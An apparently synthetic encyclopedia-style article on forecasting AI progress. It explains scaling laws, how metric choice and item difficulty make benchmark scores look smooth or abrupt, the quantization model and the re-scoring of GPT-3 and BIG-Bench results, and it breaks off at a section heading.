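# Forecasting AI benchmark scores and capability milestones: between smooth trends and single events

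## What benchmark scores and capability milestones are, and why they are hard to classify

A benchmark score summarizes an AI model's performance on a fixed set of test questions, usually as the share it got right. A capability milestone is a stated achievement that has either happened or not, such as a gold-medal result at a mathematics contest or the proof of a named conjecture. Researchers, companies and governments use both to describe how far AI has come, and forecasters try to predict both. How predictable they are depends on what produces them. Some measurements of AI models change so regularly with the size of the training run that developers plan their spending around them, while other results depend on a single discovery or a single company's decision.

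### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The loss measures the error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is 0 if the probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and about 2.30 if it was 1/10. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training. Some quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss.

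Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs. Each token requires roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it, so compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects the two. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, work with one that Microsoft AI published in October 2026 for its own models:

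L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.177)

Here C is training compute and L is the loss. The 0.696 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is never fully predictable. More compute can still reduce the other term. Its exponent is −0.177, and ten to that power is about 0.67, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Microsoft's largest model, MAI-Base-2, uses 80 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. That makes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.804. Training with ten times the compute would be very expensive and, by the formula, would lower the loss only to 0.768. Small exponents like this one are common in language models, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

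Bu and colleagues used the training curves of Microsoft's smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 saved checkpoints to forecast the rest of the large model's run. Their forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value, across a 130-fold increase in compute. That percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because most of the loss is irreducible, but the error is still only about 2% of the reducible part. They made the forecast after the run had finished, using published curves.

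The textbook treats the formula as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how the major scaling-law studies disagreed, partly because of what happens in very small models, though its own experiments suggest that careful tuning can make laws reliable even when they are fitted at a few million parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the regularity has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but that it covers technical metrics and is a poor guide to usefulness. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

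### Benchmarks and metrics

People use benchmarks to find out whether a model can do things like chemistry or fixing a program, because few care about loss for its own sake. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 academic subjects.

Every benchmark needs a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines the common ones. Exact match is 1 if the output is identical to the target answer and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The Brier score changes more gradually. For a question with two possible answers, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.49 to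 0.51, the Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.24, while the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1.

### Trend-like and event-like questions

A trend-like question is about a quantity that many small causes affect, so its past is a good guide to its future. An event-like question is about a single occurrence whose timing depends on a few decisions or discoveries.

The loss of a model with ten times MAI-Base-2's compute is about as close to a smooth trend as forecasting targets get. The curve might bend beyond the data, but a forecaster who predicted 0.768 would have good reason to expect a small error.

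The year in which AI proves the Hodge conjecture is at the other end. The conjecture concerns the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, a Taiwanese news report from late November, OpenAI has released partial results on it and the rest is open. There is no obvious curve to extrapolate, and the record of the other problems does not help much. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and then, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records, Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that a proof had been found and formally verified. Forecasts of such events are correspondingly wide. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 17 forecasters gave a median of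 December 2035 for the first Millennium problem to be resolved by AI, with the middle half of the probability running from before 2030 to August 2045 (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024).

The best score on a named benchmark next December falls between a smooth trend and a single event. Good Judgment Open asked forecasters to predict this score for Humanity's Last Exam in *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The top score at the start of February was 38.3%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The first forecasts gave a 34% chance to a result between 50 and 55%, 45% to one between 55 and 65%, and 21% to one between 65 and 75%. Forecasters who answer this way treat the score as neither pure chance nor the result of a power law.

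One way to compare losses, benchmark scores and conjectures on a single scale is to count how many separate outcomes each result averages over. A loss averages over a very large number of token predictions, so chance variation cancels out. A score on Humanity's Last Exam averages over 2,500 questions. A conjecture is in effect a benchmark with one question, scored as either solved or unsolved.

### Why a score fits neither class

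Averaging is only one reason benchmark scores are hard to classify. A score depends on the same smoothly improving probabilities as the loss, but the metric that converts them into a score can stretch, flatten or delay the improvement. Scores also depend on which questions were sampled, even with 2,500 items. If a model would answer half of all such questions correctly, chance in which ones the benchmark's makers wrote moves its score by about one percentage point either way, or about five with 100 items.

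A score also has a ceiling, often below 100%, because some answer keys are wrong. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is an example. On the page for Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, one of the considerations put the benchmark's error rate at "probably 10%". If that guess is right, a flawless mathematician would score about 90%, and the question's threshold was only about five points below the ceiling. Progress slows near the ceiling for reasons unrelated to the models, so a straight line through the earlier scores would overshoot.

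The scaling law relates loss to compute, so to forecast a score for next December, a forecaster has to guess how much compute the leading labs will use by then, and on what. Even a known loss would not determine the score. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would like loss to become the shared measure of progress across developers, and published OpenAI's own measurements for that purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival lab, objected that each lab measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. He also gave more damaging evidence, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival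 Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), that GPT-4o and o1 share a loss near 0.904 yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from post-training, the further training that follows the first long run on text.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how quickly benchmark scores rise when the loss of the underlying model stays the same. Among reasoning models with public parameters, scores on an index built from many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the best such models' scores did (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed frontier models. If it is roughly right, a forecaster who knew next December's loss exactly would still be unable to account for about half of the rise in scores.

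Finally, a benchmark score exists only if somebody trains the model and runs the test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at their largest sizes, and that the first score above chance came only when Google trained PaLM with about five times as much compute. If Google had decided not to train PaLM, the curve would have stayed flat for longer and people would have drawn conclusions from that. Labs do sometimes decide not to train or test models. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The test can also disappear. Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest tier in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*,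 which covered the period up to September 2026.

How much these dependencies matter depends on the question's wording. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns the same exam and the same day as the question about the highest score, but it requires a forecaster to know which company will release what before the deadline. A two-week delay at one lab might change the winner while barely moving the top score.

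### How a score becomes a milestone

A benchmark score is a number, while a milestone is either reached or not. Adding a threshold and a date turns a question about a score into one about a milestone, so "What will the best score be?" becomes "Will the best score be above 85% by December?" The same beliefs about future scores can make a milestone likely or unlikely, depending on the threshold. For example, the early forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam imply a 66% chance of reaching a score of 55% and a 21% chance of reaching 65%.

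Forecasters have been asked about FrontierMath both as a numerical score and as a yes-or-no threshold. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) asked for the score. An early group of 15 forecasters gave a median of 65.7%, with the middle half of forecasts between 52% and 78.5%. If that spread is treated as a bell curve, it implies roughly a one-in-six chance of passing 85%. The yes-or-no version, with a threshold of 85%, resolved No. It would have resolved No whether the best score was 30% or 84%, so the result is of very little use to someone forecasting the trend.

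Milestones are harder to score than numbers because people may disagree about whether a milestone happened at all, whereas a numerical forecast can be wrong by degrees. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster's review of predictions from that January, includes both kinds. The forecast of the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, looked clearly too low by early March. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but a closer look showed that the case was more ambiguous. The Metaculus question on Millennium problems is also hard to judge, because it requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Anthropic's model Claude, by 陳's account, and a machine-checked proof is not yet a journal article,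 so a mathematician may well regard the matter as settled while the forecasting question stays open for years.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

The puzzle in its present form goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues. They argue that large models combine a predictable loss on broad data with unpredictable specific abilities. They note that the loss follows scaling laws, and that a lower loss tends, on average, to go with better results on many tasks. A company can therefore treat a bigger model as an engineering project with a known return, which makes it easier to invest in one. But a particular task may not improve smoothly, because it is a tiny slice of everything a model can output, and performance on it can change fast while overall performance changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues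 compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

The paper gives three examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered three-digit addition problems correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. The share of correct programs generated by Google's program-writing models rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

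The first two increases may be less abrupt than they look. The model that scored 80% on addition was thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, and the large Gopher model was more than forty times the size of the small ones. With so few data points, a steep but steady climb would be hard to distinguish from a sudden jump. In the programming case, the models are closer in size and the rise is much smaller. Still, in these examples, a forecaster who had only the small models' results would have seen almost no sign of the improvement to come.

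Ganguli and colleagues describe another kind of surprise. People can ask a model anything, so some abilities go unnoticed until somebody happens to try them, and an untested ability has no score to extrapolate. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

Wei and colleagues call the abrupt cases emergent abilities, defining an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. They add that this size is not fixed for a given ability, since better data or better training can lower it.

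Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such jumps come mostly from the choice of metric, because all-or-nothing scoring can make a steady fall in per-token error look like a sudden improvement. Wei and colleagues had already accepted that this explained some of the jumps, but thought the explanation incomplete because jumps also appear on classification tasks and researchers could not use the smoother underlying loss to predict the model size at which they would occur.

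## Theory: how smooth improvement can give abrupt scores, and the reverse

The claim that emergent abilities come from the metric rests on a short hand calculation. Another short calculation shows that abilities that each appear abruptly can add up to a smooth curve. Researchers have built theories on both.

### The per-token model

Schaeffer and colleagues start with a family of models that differ only in their number of parameters, N. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power of N:

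loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have lower loss. Unlike Microsoft's scaling law, the formula has no floor on loss, because the next digit of a sum is fully predictable, so a good enough model could bring its loss on that digit close to zero. The argument would work with any smooth decline in loss.

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of a correct token:

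p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If every token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them are right is

exact match(N) = p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that a token is correct | Loss per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
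| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

The largest gain in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while a gain half that size, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49. The last column, L(1 − p), approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It falls in proportion to the error per token, so it has no flat stretch.

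When exact match is plotted against the logarithm of model size, the curve has a long flat section and then climbs. Longer answers shift the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so the climb is no steeper. This is because the answer length L only multiplies the loss, and multiplying a power law by a constant has the same effect as changing c. Scores on long answers look more abrupt because more of the flat section falls within the range of model sizes that people have tested.

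How steeply the score rises depends on α. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, require an α of about −0.93. The same curve gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which fits the reported result of under 1%. But average loss on general text falls much more slowly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an exponent of −0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available models. With that exponent, GPT-3's score would have risen only from 8% to 13%. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain why scores stay near zero at first, but a jump as large as GPT-3's also requires loss on the digits of sums to fall far faster than loss on general text.

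### Small tests and small errors

A small test makes the flat early part of a score curve look flatter than it is. The probability that a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% scores zero on 100 items is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The test would need about 3,000 items to give a 95% chance of at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, which they set at one divided by the number of items.

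In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) got around the limit without adding questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passed, up to 100,000 times, and divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. The method works only on questions that a model can't pass by guessing. On a question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

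The multiplication also magnifies forecasting errors. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.93, the exact-match score on ten tokens is 48% instead of 60%. A 2% error in per-token accuracy has become a 19% error in the score. The magnification grows with the length of the answer. Bu and colleagues forecast MAI-Base-2's loss to within about 0.0024. An error of that size in the loss on the answer tokens would change a ten-token score by about 2% of its value, but a thousand-token score by a factor of eleven.

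### When the tokens are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption isn't needed for a single question, because the chance of producing a whole answer is exactly the product of the chances of each token given the correct tokens before it, and the loss measures those conditional chances. Hu and colleagues express exact match as this product, but add that it covers only one way of writing the answer. A model may be able to write "123" as one token or as three, and many questions have several acceptable answers.

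The more serious simplification is using one average accuracy for every token and every question. Suppose the average is 0.90, but half the questions are easy, with 0.99 accuracy per token, and half are hard, with 0.81. Exact match on ten tokens is then 90% on the easy half and 12% on the hard half, for an average of 51%, while the simple formula gives 35%. If the model instead got every token right on nine questions in ten and every token wrong on the tenth, exact match would be 90% and would rise linearly with per-token accuracy. A model that made exactly one mistake in every answer, perhaps by mishandling the same carried digit, would also have a per-token accuracy of 0.90, but its exact-match score would be zero.

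An average per-token accuracy of 0.90 is compatible with any exact-match score from 0 to 90%, depending on how the errors are distributed across answers. The per-token model shows how a score can change abruptly, but predicting the actual score also requires knowing that distribution.

According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Okawa and colleagues showed that an ability made up of several smoothly improving skills can appear suddenly, because the skills' success rates multiply.

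### Items with their own thresholds

Now suppose that each item on a benchmark has a compute threshold, below which every model fails it and above which every model solves it. The benchmark score at compute C is then the share of items whose thresholds lie below C.

If the base-10 logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve with mean 24 and standard deviation σ, the score is

score(C) = Φ((log₁₀ C − 24) / σ)

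where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With σ = 1, the score rises from 16% at 10²³ FLOPs to 84% at 10²⁵. Every item flips in an instant, yet the benchmark takes a hundredfold increase in compute to go from poor to good. With σ = 0.2, the same rise takes place between 10^23.8 and 10^24.2, a factor of only 2.5. Near the middle of the curve, one doubling of compute moves the score from 44% to 56% in the varied benchmark and from 23% to 77% in the uniform one.

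In this model, a benchmark's score rises smoothly when its items are varied enough that their thresholds are spread out. Scores on a benchmark that runs from school exercises to research problems should climb gradually, while scores on a set of three-digit additions, all about equally hard, could jump. Even a varied benchmark's score would jump if one new training method lowered many of the thresholds at once.

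A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold for a single conjecture might describe that uncertainty with the same bell curve, which gives a 16% chance that 10²³ FLOPs is enough and an 84% chance that 10²⁵ is. These percentages are only probabilities for the conjecture, whereas for a benchmark they are forecasts of the score.

In real data, the spread of difficulty can change the mathematical form of a curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at each problem, with the number of attempts, k, taking the place of training compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1, this is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. They tested Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and the failure rate on each problem fell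 exponentially, as expected.

The average failure rate across the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of k, because problems with a very small p stay unsolved for a long time and soon make up most of the failures. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. More generally, the researchers prove that for large k the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A forecaster who looked only at the average might conclude that each problem's failure rate falls slowly with repeated attempts, when for most problems it falls quickly.

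### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues propose that something like the item-threshold model underlies the scaling laws. In their theory, predicting text requires a very large number of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A model learns the most useful quanta first, and scaling up lets it learn more.

Their third assumption concerns how often each quantum is useful. They number the quanta from the most to the least used, and suppose that the share of tokens that depend on the k-th quantum is

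p_k ∝ k^−(β+1)

with β positive. Tokens whose quantum the model has learned have a low loss, a, and the others have a higher loss, b. After n quanta, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the combined share of all the quanta still to come. That share is proportional to n^−β, so the loss above the floor falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the loss follows the same power law in N.

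The exponent for data is different. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D examples in the training set, the last quantum it can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. So n is proportional to D^(1/(β+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−β/(β+1)).

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a marker for the subtask and 100 other bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some subtasks were common and others rare, with frequencies following a power law with β = 0.4. The networks failed each subtask below a rough threshold of data or parameters and succeeded above it, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers had designed the problem to contain separate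 skills.

The evidence from language is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one particular size. More typically it improved at several sizes, which the paper interprets as many quanta helping to predict the same token. But there was only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops might be differences between random seeds. The paper also sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters that seemed to use the same parts of the smallest model, to see whether the cluster sizes followed the predicted power law. The theory implied a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. A predicted slope of −1.4 would also have been within that margin, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

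Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. Since predictions of most tokens improve gradually, they concede that a theory based on a smooth process might be simpler. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises two further objections. The first is that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. The second is that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, often without finding a skill that a person would recognize, which limits the theory's use in forecasting. Theorists still build on it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why a larger model helps less when fresh text runs out, because repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills, even if the model has room for them.

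Under this theory, a task's benchmark score should climb gradually if the quanta it requires are spread widely along the sequence, and jump if it requires only one quantum or several that lie close together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast when a model will acquire an ability by estimating how often the ability would help to predict the training text. For example, if a skill is useful in one training example in a million and takes a thousand uses to learn, a model should acquire it after about a billion examples. Nobody has a good way to find either the frequency or the required number of uses for an ability like proving theorems.

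The quantization model and the per-token model explain abrupt scores differently. In the per-token model, the probability of a correct token improves smoothly, and the metric turns that improvement into a jump. In the quantization model, the probability itself can jump on a particular item, and averaging produces the smooth curve. Both could be right about different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose tests on real outputs support the metric explanation in many cases, call the quantization model "a very interesting hypothesis". Later experiments have found some jumps that remain when the metric is changed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities arise sharply even when measured by the probability of the correct token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes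 that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

### Continuous and predictable

A curve is continuous if a small change in compute changes the score only slightly. It is predictable if you can forecast a larger model's score from the scores of smaller ones. A curve can have either property without the other. For example, water starts to boil abruptly, but you can predict when from its temperature. Conversely, a benchmark score can rise continuously and still surprise forecasters.

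The uniform benchmark with σ = 0.2 has a continuous score curve, but at 10²³ FLOPs the formula gives a score of about three in ten million, which would be zero on any real test, and with ten times the compute it gives 50%. A forecaster who knew the mean and spread of the thresholds could draw the whole curve in advance. A forecaster who had to estimate them from the items already solved would have no data to use until just before the rise. With σ = 1, the score at 10²³ FLOPs is already 16%, which gives the second forecaster something to extrapolate from.

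Knowing only that jumps will happen does not help forecast them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, which a measurement could refute, from the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as error falls. They argue that the second claim is not falsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

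Switching to a continuous metric does not always help either. On a multiple-choice question, the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option out of four. The model gets the point if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, because the correct option then has the highest probability, but not if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over all four options, is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. So a forecaster who knew only the exact probability of the correct option could not work out the model's accuracy or its Brier score.

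A model can become more likely to produce the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still start getting the question wrong. Suppose a question has two options and, as the model grows, the probability of the right one among all possible continuations rises from 0.02 to 0.04, while the probability of the wrong one rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The loss on the right answer improves, but that answer's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67% to 44%.

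To measure this effect, the same researchers calculated how closely each measure tracked training compute on individual items, across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of items. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of items had a correlation that high. The share was about as low for the Brier score and lower still for accuracy. These figures are for single items, and an average over a benchmark may well be steadier. The researchers argue that the fluctuations do not simply cancel, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change which option has the highest probability. They leave open how much modeling the wrong options too would improve forecasts.

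Hu and colleagues describe a case in which extrapolation can fail even though the smooth quantity is observable. In the per-token model, the negative logarithm of the success rate is a power law in model size, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. They tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up a deliberately unusual pattern from a few examples. On five tasks the line bent, and success grew faster and faster as model size increased. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

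Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task. If the model's success rate is that of its best mechanism, a slowly improving mechanism can determine the rate in small models until a faster-improving one overtakes it. A curve built from two such mechanisms fitted the results better than a straight line, but they fitted it after seeing the larger models' results. Extrapolating from the small models alone would have continued the slower line and underestimated the larger models' scores.

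## Re-scoring existing outputs: is emergence an artifact of the metric?

The per-token model shows that a metric can make steady improvement look like a jump, but not that the published jumps arose this way. To test whether they did, researchers used other metrics to rescore answers that AI models had already given.

### The reported jumps

Wei and colleagues took many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. One test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it at sizes below 13 billion parameters, the size at which training took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher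 did no better than chance, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points above chance. GPT-3 did not beat chance on TruthfulQA at any size, but the test's makers had chosen the questions to make it fail.

Some of the examples are techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. With LaMDA, this did not work better than asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOPs.

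LaMDA's jump in arithmetic is better evidence of abruptness than Gopher's on TruthfulQA. LaMDA came in 13 sizes, and the three largest are about a factor of five apart in compute. Gopher came in only four sizes, and the largest took 43 times as much compute as the second largest, so its score could have climbed gradually within that gap.

Two of the researchers also went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and labeled the emergent ones. They found no clear pattern in the subjects that produced jumps. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

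To see how much of the jumps came from scoring, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer for six of the tasks on which LaMDA jumped. The loss fell even among the small models whose scores were flat. But on the three tasks where the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. The scores had hidden some early progress on these tasks, but the improvement in the models' outputs seems to have sped up as well.

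### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues began their 2023 tests with GPT-3 because anyone could query it. They asked four versions, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped, as earlier papers had reported. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the average number of errors fell steadily as the models grew.

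They then generated more problems to see whether the small models' scores were really zero. With enough problems, every version of GPT-3 got exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the per-token model predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability at the tasks. The evidence that improvement was smooth is weaker, because it comes from four model sizes, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that the edit-distance curves are somewhat irregular and that the 2023 paper gives no error bounds or statistical test for the fit to its model. They also object to the paper's logarithmic axis for accuracy in the larger test. Accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100%, which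 they consider a jump even if it looks gradual on that axis. Both descriptions fit the data. The logarithmic plot makes the small models' progress visible, while a linear plot is closer to what a user would notice.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it is only one edit away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 5000, then 4999 is off by one but has every digit wrong. A small model could also lower its edit distance without getting better at addition, just by learning that the answer should be a number with four or five digits.

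So a steady fall in edit distance does not show that the models were steadily learning to add. Edit distance could still help a forecaster, who only needs a measure that starts to change early and has a stable relation to the final score. The GPT-3 test did not establish whether edit distance has such a relation.

### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to the outputs of most other model families, so they worked from published scores. They reasoned that a jump reflecting a real change in what a model can do should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few metrics.

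To find candidates, they calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The emergence score is negative if the model with the best score is smaller than the one with the worst. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes the formula to the makers of BIG-Bench, who called it breakthroughness. Five models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% get an emergence score of 4. Five that score 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 50% get 400, because the typical step is tiny compared with the whole rise.

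At most five of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, the researchers also used a list of cases that Wei had labeled by hand. Those cases fell under four metrics, with more than 92% under multiple-choice grade or exact match.

Berti and colleagues argue that the emergence score is too strict. They put the cutoff at 100 and give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. If scores run from 0 to 100%, a curve can reach 100 only if its median step is one point or less. The formula therefore detects a jump only when the curve is flat for most of its length, and misses jumps that follow a gradual rise. A forecaster could be badly wrong about those jumps too. Someone who saw 5, 10 and 20% and noticed the doubling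 would have expected 40% next, not 90%. The objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-labeled cases.

The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If it used them for nine tasks in ten, about nine in ten jumps would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues can partly answer this, since BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics.

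They also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, and among so many combinations a few curves will jump by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Its own figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for the warning to hold.

Wei and colleagues had already argued that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, LaMDA's scores rose sharply at the same model size under every available metric, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also harsh. In its usual form, BLEU multiplies the overlap in single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an output that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero, even if it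 is a perfect three-word answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token made both BLEU and ROUGE scores fall steeply.

This reply considerably weakens the evidence from the partial-credit examples, but not the evidence from bends in the loss, which is about as smooth a metric as there is. The clearest bend is in a task that asks for a transcription in the International Phonetic Alphabet.

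### Re-scoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers

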